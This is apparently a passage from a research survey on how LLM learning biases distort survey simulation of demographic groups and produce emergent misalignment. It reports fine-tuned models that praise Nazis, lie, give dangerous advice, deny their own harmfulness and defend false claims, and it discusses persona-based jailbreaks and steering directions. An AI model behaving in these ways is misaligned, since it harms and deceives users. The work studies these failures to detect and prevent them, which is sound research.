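Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation. They gave 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, on subjects such as sex, income and health insurance. All the models tended to favor whichever answer was labeled A, the smaller ones very strongly. GPT-2 could seem to represent a mostly male or mostly female population, depending on which option came first.

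The researchers suspected that models favor "A" because it often begins English sentences. To test this, they changed the label "B" to "I", which begins sentences even more often, and the small models then favored "I". The bias is therefore a structured error, since the frequency of a letter in ordinary text predicts which label the models favor.

The researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options to cancel the bias. The base models' averages were close to an even split on every question, whatever the model's size. Post-trained models' averages were further from an even split, but not reliably closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

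A model that responds only to the letters will always produce an even split after shuffling, so an even average doesn't mean that the model is undecided. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 80% whatever A stands for. "Male" then gets 80% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, which averages to 50%.

Evenly spread answers also make a model look more like some groups than others. Suppose 55% of one group and 80% of another say yes to a question, and the model gives yes a 50% probability. Its alignment is 0.95 with the first group and 0.70 with the second, although it has no information about either. In every survey they examined, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the more the models seemed to resemble it. On Pew's questions, the low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups have the most even answers in their categories.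 People over 65 and widowed people, whom all of Santurkar's models matched poorly, have the least even answers.

This accounts well for the base models, but less well for the post-trained ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberal and educated groups could also come from the order of the options. However, they didn't test the OpenAI models that had shown the shift, because running them on the Pew questions would have cost too much. Among the models they did test, the three post-trained ones that had used the most computing power in pretraining didn't follow the pattern before shuffling. Santurkar and colleagues had also changed the order of the options and report that their results held.

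### Partial pooling

In many studies, researchers tell the model to answer as a member of a particular group. Statistics suggests how a learner with little information about that group is likely to go wrong.

Suppose a pollster has only ten respondents from a small group. Their answers are a noisy guide to the group, while the majority's answers are plentiful but may not apply. Partial pooling is a standard way to combine the two:

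estimate = (n × group rate + k × majority rate) / (n + k).

Here n is the number of observations of the group, and the pooling weight k is the number of observations that the majority rate counts as. If 80% of the ten respondents say yes, the majority rate is 10%, and k is 40, then the estimate is (8 + 4)/50, or 24%. The table shows how the estimate changes as observations accumulate if the group's rate stays at 80%.

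| Observations of the group | Estimate | Share of the gap with the majority that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 20% |
| 40 | 45% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 96% |

The best value of k depends on how much groups usually differ. A weight of 40 is about right when the majority rate is 10% and groups typically differ from it by about 5 percentage points. Pooling then reduces the error for most groups, but it gives a badly wrong estimate for an unusual group in which 80% say yes.

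If p is the group's true rate, the expected error is

k/(n + k) × (majority rate − p).

Errors should therefore skew toward the majority. They should be largest for groups that are both unusual and poorly documented, and shrink as data accumulate.

Nobody has shown that language models compute this formula. But a network uses the same parameters for every group and tends to learn common patterns first, so it should make similar errors. The small transformers that Zucchet and colleagues trained on biographies, for example, learned which answers were common overall before they learned about individuals.

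Logistic regression, a much simpler learner with no character, also shrinks differences between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, trained a logistic regression on people's survey answers, with a penalty on large coefficients that draws the estimates for different groups together. The predicted differences between groups were typically 74% of their real size in one survey and 55% in another.

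### Are poorly documented groups pulled toward the majority?

Several studies find that models are less accurate about populations that probably appear less often in their training text. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey in 59 countries and found that models were more accurate for the richer and more technologically advanced countries. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that errors were smaller in countries with higher internet use and income per person, though neither factor explained more than 27% of the variation between countries.

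More training also helps. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tested 85 models trained on the same collection of web text with different amounts of computing power. The models' predictions of World Values Survey answers improved steadily as computing power increased. The researchers expect slower progress in predicting the opinions of underrepresented populations.

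These results fit partial pooling, but they show only how large the errors are, not whether the errors lean toward the majority's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo's objection may also apply, because a model that spreads its answers fairly evenly across the options will be less accurate about any country where people mostly agree.

Comparing groups of different sizes within one survey raises a similar problem. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports how well a fine-tuned model simulated 812 political independents, 365 liberals and 215 conservatives. It did best on the independents by all four measures, as expected from pooling, since they were the largest group. But independents probably also hold views closer to the average, which would make them easier to predict whatever the size of their group. The conservatives were the smallest group, yet the model did better on them than on the liberals by two of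 the four measures.

People who belong to several groups at once provide a better test, because less text describes each combination. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with every such subgroup that had at least 20 respondents in 15 Pew polls. Among real people, the effects of separate identities roughly add up. But when the researchers gave a model two identities, one identity alone explained its answers better than the sum of both in 75 to 82% of subgroups.

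When a model ignores an identity, it gives the subgroup the estimate for a larger group, which is an extreme form of pooling. Sensible pooling would keep the more informative identity, but the models systematically discarded race and religion, which had the strongest effects on real opinions. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports an even more extreme result, in which replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity moved the answers by less than 2% of their error.

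Wang, Shan and Ku tested eleven post-trained models on two surveys. They gave each model a real respondent's demographic profile and eight of that person's earlier answers, then asked it another question. The differences between the simulated groups were typically about a fifth of their real size. For example, real Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than real White respondents to say that reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. A regression gave a difference of 17 points, but it had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the same question.

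Pooling is a weaker explanation for other errors in this study. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate retirement income, yet seven models put atheists above Catholics. Pooling both groups equally would shrink the difference but not reverse it. Pooling can reverse a difference only if both groups lie on the same side of the majority and the one further from it has much less data. Of the differences that the models showed clearly, about one in nine pointed the wrong way.

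*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports one error of each kind, both about how long people keep their windows open. The model predicted almost no difference between city and county residents (0.07), but city residents actually kept their windows open longer (0.41), which is the kind of error pooling predicts. The model also predicted that Black respondents would keep their windows open for much less time than White respondents (−0.41), when the real difference was small and in the opposite direction (0.11). A false difference this large looks more like a stereotype.

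A direct test of pooling would use a base model with public training data. Researchers would count how often the text describes each group's views on a subject, then measure what share of the group's real distance from the majority the model reproduces. Pooling predicts a share of n/(n + k), which rises toward 1 as the count n grows. None of these studies measured this.

### A shifted average and lost variety

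Pooling moves a group's average, but it doesn't necessarily make the group's members more alike. In the worked example, 80% of the real group say yes, and the pooled estimate is far too low at 24%. The variance of a yes/no answer is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, so the simulated group's answers vary slightly more (0.18) than the real group's (0.16).

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared written answers from 3,200 people with those of four post-trained models told to speak as someone with one of 16 identities. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure and for nearly every identity. In 100 responses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on a rating scale. Raising GPT-4's sampling temperature to 1.4 made it write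 nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

The models also lost variety when they answered as men or as White people, so a shortage of text about small groups can't be the main cause. The researchers blame cross-entropy because, they say, it rewards likely text. But cross-entropy is lowest when a model matches the proportions in its data, so it discourages this loss of variety. Mode collapse in post-training is a more likely cause, though the study included no base models that could confirm this.

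The researchers in the same study also asked people outside each group to imitate its members, and some of the models' answers resembled these imitations more than the group's own answers. This was common for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

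Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to the training text, in which outsiders often write the passages that name a group. More text of this kind would not correct the error. The problem also affected White people, who are well documented but seldom mention their own race. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name typical of the group often brought the answers closer to what members of the group had written.

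In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions. The models simulated six groups, four of them political, and answered 59 Pew questions in their own words, as if in an interview, which avoids any bias toward option letters. The distances between the groups' answers averaged 66 to 70% of their real size in the base models and 2.0 to 2.2 times their real size in the post-trained models.

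The base models' results are consistent with pooling, though none of the six groups is small or obscure. The post-trained models instead exaggerated the differences between groups while producing much more uniform text. They didn't seem to lack the relevant knowledge, since two of the three did better than their base versions when asked to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each answer.

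Concentrating probability on the most likely answers could cause both the uniformity and the exaggeration. In the earlier example, an exponent of 6 turned a slight preference for the number 7 into a strong one. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, the same exponent changes those rates to about 92% and 8%, widening the gap from 20 points to 84. But if 80% of one group and 95% of another say yes, both rates rise above 99.9% and the gap nearly disappears.

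The choice of statistic may help explain why Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models doubled the differences, while Wang, Shan and Ku found that the differences shrank to a fifth, even though both studies used questions from the same Pew survey. The first figure is an average of distances, so a few very large gaps can raise it substantially. The second is a median that counts reversed differences as negative, so it will be low if many gaps disappear or reverse. The two studies also used different groups and prompts, so the statistics may not explain the whole disagreement.

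*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) also reports exaggeration in two Claude and two Llama models. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. This percentage can rise because the group averages move apart or because answers within each group vary less. For example, if two equally large groups average 2.9 and 3.1 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, group membership explains 1% of the variation. If the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and the averages stay the same, it explains 20%.

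Chen and colleagues also measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups directly and found that the models made it two to four times too large. Part of this excess may be noise, because the researchers simulated only about 100 respondents per question but took the human figures from the full surveys.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) separates the two effects better. When seven models received a short demographic profile, six gave answers that varied too little within groups, and five exaggerated the differences between groups. When the models received dialogue instead, only two exaggerated the differences, but all seven gave answers that varied too little within groups. The short profile therefore seems to cause much of the exaggeration, but it can't be the only cause of the lost variety.

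Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest a persona explanation for the lost variety. A post-trained model may be simulating an assistant who is playing a survey respondent, so that one character shapes every answer. They also mention a simpler possibility, that post-training concentrates probability without involving any character. Sampling a base model at a low temperature would help decide between the two. If its answers became as uniform as the post-trained model's and its group differences doubled, the persona explanation would be unnecessary.

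### Does a stable political lean amount to a trait?

The political lean of post-trained models is better evidence of a character. Partial pooling would draw answers toward the majority in the training text, but OpenAI's post-trained models moved toward the views of liberal and educated people, who were not the groups its base models had matched best. text-davinci-003's answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates, and it assigned a probability of over 99% to approval of Joe Biden.

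*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that four other models also generally leaned left, both on separate political topics and on two further political tests. A trait should produce this consistency, but a bias toward the letter A would not be expected to favor one side across different tests.

Santurkar and colleagues measured a model's consistency as the share of topics on which the group it matched best was also its best match overall. Text-davinci-003 averaged 57.5% and the base model ada scored 62.2%, so models without a trained character can also score high. Even text-davinci-003 matched conservatives best on some topics, such as religion. The post-trained models were more consistent in matching educated people.

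The lean may also depend on the form of the question. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a post-trained model completed 84 unfinished sentences on political subjects, all with a balanced range of views. Multiple-choice tests don't allow a balanced answer, so they may record which option the model defaults to when it has to choose. But neutral prose doesn't rule out a political character, since a person with strong opinions can also write a balanced summary.

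Different models share some of the lean. *Wrong Together* (2026) compared six simulators on 60 survey questions in 12 countries and found a shared error that was the same for every country. Pooling doesn't predict this, because its errors should vary with how unusual and how well documented each country is. A similar assistant character in all six models could produce a constant error, but so could similar training data.

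If the lean came from the people who rated answers during post-training, it could still be either a trait or a learned bias. The model might have learned from the ratings to simulate a liberal, educated person, or it might have learned many separate answers that such people prefer. Only in the first case should it show the same lean on subjects the ratings didn't cover.

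## Emergent misalignment: a case that favours the persona explanation

If training gives a model a trait, the trait should also appear on subjects that the training didn't cover. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found an example, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for Python code and the assistant writes code with a security flaw, which the user didn't ask for and the assistant doesn't mention. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

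The training set had 6,000 examples. Nadaf (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. A second model judged the answers and counted them as misaligned only if they were also reasonably coherent, so garbled text didn't raise the rate.

The effect doesn't depend on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Wrong answers in every subject produced broad misalignment, whereas right answers didn't. The model trained on bad car advice put robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money. The researchers trained each model with three seeds, so an unlucky training run can't explain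 the pattern.

### The same code, but the user asks for it

In the most informative control, the assistant wrote nearly the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The persona explanation predicts this, because someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably careless or hostile, while someone who supplies them for a lesson is just being helpful.

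Bayes' rule makes the argument more exact. If c is a possible character for the assistant, then

P(c | examples) ∝ P(c) × P(answers | requests, c).

Suppose a malicious assistant is only 1% more likely than a helpful one to write each flawed answer. Over 6,000 independent examples, the odds that the assistant is malicious rise by a factor of 1.01^6000, or about 10^26. If the user requests the flaws, both characters are equally likely to write them, and the odds stay the same.

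The calculation predicts too large a shift. It would leave hardly any trace of the helpful assistant, but most of the real model's answers were normal. One reason may be that a third character, who is helpful except when writing code, fits the examples just as well as the malicious one. The result then depends on the learner's inductive bias, P(c), which is how readily it adopts each character before it sees any examples.

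Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned the control into a method. They left the training answers unchanged but put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example, then removed it for testing. This greatly reduced misalignment from three datasets. An instruction saying that the assistant's code often contains a subtle error also worked. A very similar instruction that mentioned code but not errors did not work, so adding arbitrary text isn't enough.

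Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully. Tan and colleagues explain it without reference to character. If the instruction already makes the answer likely, the model has less to learn from it. When the probability p of the correct token rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit, p − 1, falls in magnitude from 0.9 to 0.1. The same method also works for habits that have little to do with character. When the training prompt told models to speak Spanish, models trained on answers in capitalized Spanish learned to capitalize but still answered in English. Inoculation therefore shows that what a model learns depends on how strongly it already expects the answer, but it doesn't establish that the model represents a person.

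The control is also less clear-cut than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on the educational examples, gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from the training requests. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both datasets and found misalignment in 1.8 to 5.2% of answers after the ordinary insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after the educational version, the reverse of the original result. The contrast seems to depend on the model, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

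### What the other learning biases would predict

A model that falls back on frequent text should drift toward common answers, such as a popular city when it does not know where someone was born. Praise for Nazis is not a common answer to a question about dinner guests, and the fine-tuning examples contained none. Partial pooling does not explain the praise either, because it would move answers about code and answers about other subjects closer to an overall average, and the average assistant answer is polite.

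An output layer that is too narrow would distort the balance between particular words, such as "king" and "woman". Models trained on secure and insecure code have output layers of the same width, so width can't explain why only the model trained on insecure code becomes hostile. Mass covering would spread probability over bad text of every kind, but the hostile model's answers are coherent and harmful in a recognizable way.

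None of these biases explains why the user's reason for wanting the code should affect a later conversation about something else. However, training could make a model more likely to give harmful answers in general without the model representing a character. That explanation fits less easily with a result from Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found that it also became somewhat misaligned. Popular tastes had no such effect. Nothing in the examples is harmful, so the model presumably connected odd tastes with harmful answers through what it had learned about the people who express those tastes.

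### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the character in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text, which produced 2.1 million features. They then selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers.

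The researchers tested which of these features affected behaviour by steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in the network's activity as it generates text. Of the ten features that stood out, the one with the strongest effect was what they called the "toxic persona" feature. It responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and also to prompts that try to get around a chatbot's safety training by giving it a new persona. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

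Subtracting the direction provides better evidence than adding it. Adding a direction associated with villains would probably produce villainous text even if fine-tuning worked in some other way, but subtracting it should restore normal answers only if the fine-tuned model's misbehaviour depends on it. Activity along this direction also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

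Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Several of the other features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in those trained on subtly wrong advice, and the former also gave more absurd answers. These results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens several kinds of speaker.

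### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, started from a named trait instead of searching through features. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as comparing a model's activity when it is instructed to be evil with its activity when it is instructed to be kind. The difference is a direction, or vector, for that trait. Marks and colleagues report that steering with such vectors induces evil, flattery or invented facts, and that both prompts and fine-tuning move models along the same vectors. We would expect this if fine-tuning made permanent a character that a prompt can call up temporarily.

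Nadaf extracted a related set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed identical responses under prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, so the difference in its activations reflected the speaker's description, not the content of the responses. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a broad character can be separated from the narrow lesson.

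In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the ordinary helpful character instead of a harmful one. They had three post-trained models answer the same questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard, and averaged the models' internal activity for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average role to the model's default behaviour. It is close to the direction along which the roles differ most.

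Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. One model, told to act as an economist, normally described itself as a language model developed by Alibaba, but after steering it described itself as born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training. Keeping activity along the axis from falling below a typical level cut these harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

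Lu and colleagues then steered two base models along the axis. When completing "My job is to", the steered models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the Assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents. The axis doesn't measure malice, though. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often.

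### Does inductive bias select the persona?

These results don't explain why training changes a whole character when it could have taught one bad habit. Wang and colleagues suggest that a misaligned persona makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable, so strengthening it lowers the loss. The persona's other behaviours also become more likely because the network already associates them with it.

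In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this general solution with a narrow one. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave the general solution. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they added a KL penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower loss for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that its loss rose less when they disturbed it.

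Training adjusts the existing parameters in small steps, so it should tend to find solutions that need only a small change. This preference is an inductive bias. If the general solution is also a persona, the two explanations are compatible, because the learning bias determines which character training selects, and that character determines how the model behaves on other subjects.

Efficiency alone is not enough to support the last step. "Give bad advice" is simpler than "give bad advice, but only about medicine", so a learner that prefers simple rules might drop the condition without adopting any character. The experiment with artistic tastes gives some of the missing support, because the unconditional version of liking odd music is liking odd things in general, not harming people. The harmful solution is efficient in that case because of an association the network learned in pretraining.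 The inductive bias towards a persona therefore comes partly from the training text, and a network trained on text without villains might not have it.

If efficiency selects the solution, changing which solution is most efficient should change the result. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with a small number of added parameters moved them toward a misaligned persona, while fine-tuning all the parameters on the same data moved them away from it. According to the paper, reusing the persona is the most efficient way to reduce the loss when capacity is limited, and a larger capacity allows the model to learn the narrow task separately. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports that OpenAI's service adjusts all the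 weights of its GPT models and that these become misaligned too.

Changing the data has a clearer effect. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. A model that is malicious everywhere would predict those conversations badly. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions at most 0.4% of the time. When the researchers also told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. The model had learned to be malicious only in settings that resembled the code. A narrower solution is therefore not very hard to learn when some of the examples require it, though here the harmful behaviour still spread well beyond code.

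### How far the misalignment spreads

Li and colleagues offer the main challenge to the persona explanation. They used each model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 user prompts were to the fine-tuning data. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This looks like ordinary generalization from the training examples to similar prompts.

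By contrast, when the researchers told a model to be evil, similarity to the data hardly mattered on average, with a mean correlation of −0.08 across four models. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the correlations for individual models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In the Olmo model, the instruction produced almost the same correlation (−0.66) as fine-tuning did (−0.65).

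The result rules out a character that is equally malicious everywhere, but it is less of a problem for the persona selection model, which allows context to affect which version of the Assistant appears. Similarity predicts where the harm will occur, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should lead to praise for dictators.

Li and colleagues' second objection is that the internal direction for misalignment varies with the training data. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. Rewriting the same lessons in a different format, such as code instead of advice, roughly halved misalignment on average. If misalignment came from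 a single stored villainous persona, it shouldn't depend so much on the format of the lessons.

The same dependence makes it hard to be sure that the misalignment is gone. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated it with 120 examples of secure code, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it still appeared when prompts resembled code, even after further training on 10,000 helpful conversations. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces much of an apparently instant recovery in its own experiments to differences in the length of the training answers. Misalignment can also return in inoculated models when a prompt resembles the original instruction, even if it means the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts most effective at bringing it back produce internal activity closest to that of the original instruction.

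### How coherent is the new character?

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked six fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model which of two descriptions fitted them, an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, although they also gave harmful answers. The insecure-code model, for example, gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts for 65% of 350 questions.

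When shown one of its own harmful answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers. These denials don't disprove a persona, because a deceptive villain might also deny being harmful. But if the persona explanation fits both confession and denial, it can't predict which will occur. A simpler explanation is that some datasets change how the model describes itself, while others mostly leave the description from its earlier training in place.

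Costa and Vicente examined whether fine-tuning damages a model's ability to play characters. They gave models 100 personas and asked each to rate moral statements from 0 to 5. The share of GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code. It also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind accounts for a good part of the change. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent, though less so after secure code. The insecure-code models did not do detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge. The characters these models play seem to have become cruder as well as darker, and a switch to a different persona that left the others intact wouldn't explain that.

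### Do the models represent their false claims as true?

An assistant that plays Aristotle can say that the Sun orbits the Earth while still representing the statement as false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether emergent misalignment works the same way. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

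Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures added only 0.05 to the scores of false claims those figures would have accepted. Emergent misalignment added 0.28 to the scores of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. When told that many experts disagreed, the role-playing models defended their false claims 14% of the time and the misaligned model 56% of the time. The misaligned model defended false claims more often than true ones.

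The shift of 0.28 is still far less than the full distance between false and true, and the probes may respond partly to how plausible or familiar a statement sounds. The defence rates offer some protection against that problem because they don't rely on the probes, but a model trained to be hostile might defend any offensive statement regardless of how it represents the facts. The two kinds of model were also tested on different claims.

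Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. If so, persona selection describes only part of what the training does. Another possibility is that the role-playing model still has its usual Assistant character, pretending to be Aristotle, while training on insecure code or bad advice changes the Assistant itself. A more thorough method of character training gave results between the two. Models trained that way defended the historical figures' false beliefs 62% of the time, and their probe scores rose by 0.12, so deliberately training a character can produce some of the same changes.

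In this study too, a minority of answers to open-ended questions met the standard for misalignment. The rate was 6% for the Llama model, and the highest rate among the three models was 12.6%. A persona can explain what those answers have in common, but nobody can yet predict which of a model's answers to the same question will be harmful.

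## Consistent and inconsistent errors in reasoning models

A model fine-tuned on insecure code may answer a question harmfully on one attempt and normally on the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error in ordinary reasoning models is inconsistent in this way. They wanted to know whether very capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

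Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on the paper, proposed that smarter things tend to behave less coherently. In a small survey, five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey reflects the impressions of eleven people, so the 2026 experiments are much better evidence.

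### Bias and variance

The method is to ask one model the same question many times. On each attempt the model gives a distribution f over the possible answers, which may put everything on one option. The average cross-entropy then splits exactly into two parts:

E[−log f(right answer)] = KL(y‖f̄) + E[KL(f̄‖f)].

Here y puts all its probability on the right answer. The model's typical answer, f̄, comes from averaging its log probabilities over all attempts and rescaling. The first part of the error, called bias² by analogy with older formulas for squared error, measures how far the typical answer is from the right one. The second part, the variance, measures how far single attempts stray from the typical answer. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, each summed over all questions. A score of 0 means the model always makes the same mistakes, and a score of 1 means none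 of its mistakes are consistent.

Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is A, and two models each answer 30 times without choosing it. One always picks B, while the other picks B, C and D ten times each. Both give A a probability of zero, which would make the error infinite, so Hägele and colleagues replace zeros with 10^−12, whose negative logarithm is 27.6.

| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
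|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 27.6 | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 27.6 | 10.3 | 17.3 | 0.63 |

The second model scores below 1 because it consistently avoids the right answer. If it chose among all four options at random, it would score 0.93. A version of the measure based on squared differences gives the second model 0.33 instead of 0.63, so scores can be compared only within the same version. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both versions.

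They sampled fixed models and did not retrain them, so an accident of a model's training run counts as bias.

### Longer reasoning

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also had to fix bugs in real software (SWE-bench) and answer safety questions, such as whether they would accept being shut down. Each model attempted every question or task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, it made three attempts with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt.

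Error incoherence rose in every setting with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. For Qwen3 on GPQA, the rise was nearly the same at every model size, although the larger models were more accurate.

Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was clearly higher in the longer one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the pattern could still come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one.

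Another result suggests that long reasoning is a symptom of inconsistency, not its cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning made a model's answers less consistent, error-incoherence should have risen. The model may simply be struggling when an attempt runs unusually long.

Reasoning can also make errors more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can each answer with or without reasoning, using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to agree when reasoning was on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on one ten-option test, the probability of agreement rose from 60% to 75%. The models also got fewer questions wrong when they reasoned, but the effect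 remained in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions the model often got wrong in both modes.

These findings don't conflict, because Althoubi compares wrong answers only with each other. Suppose a model answers a question correctly five times and picks B the other three times. Its wrong answers agree perfectly, but its error-incoherence is almost 1, because its typical answer is right and every mistake departs from it.

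Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging would not produce the right answer for either the model that always picks B or the model that scatters among B, C and D. It is also impractical for an AI agent whose actions cannot be undone.

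### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions and tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed the same pattern on MMLU, but in Llama 3 models error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest questions.

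Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that the measure can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. For models that answer with a single letter, error-incoherence is roughly

(answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (wrong answers).

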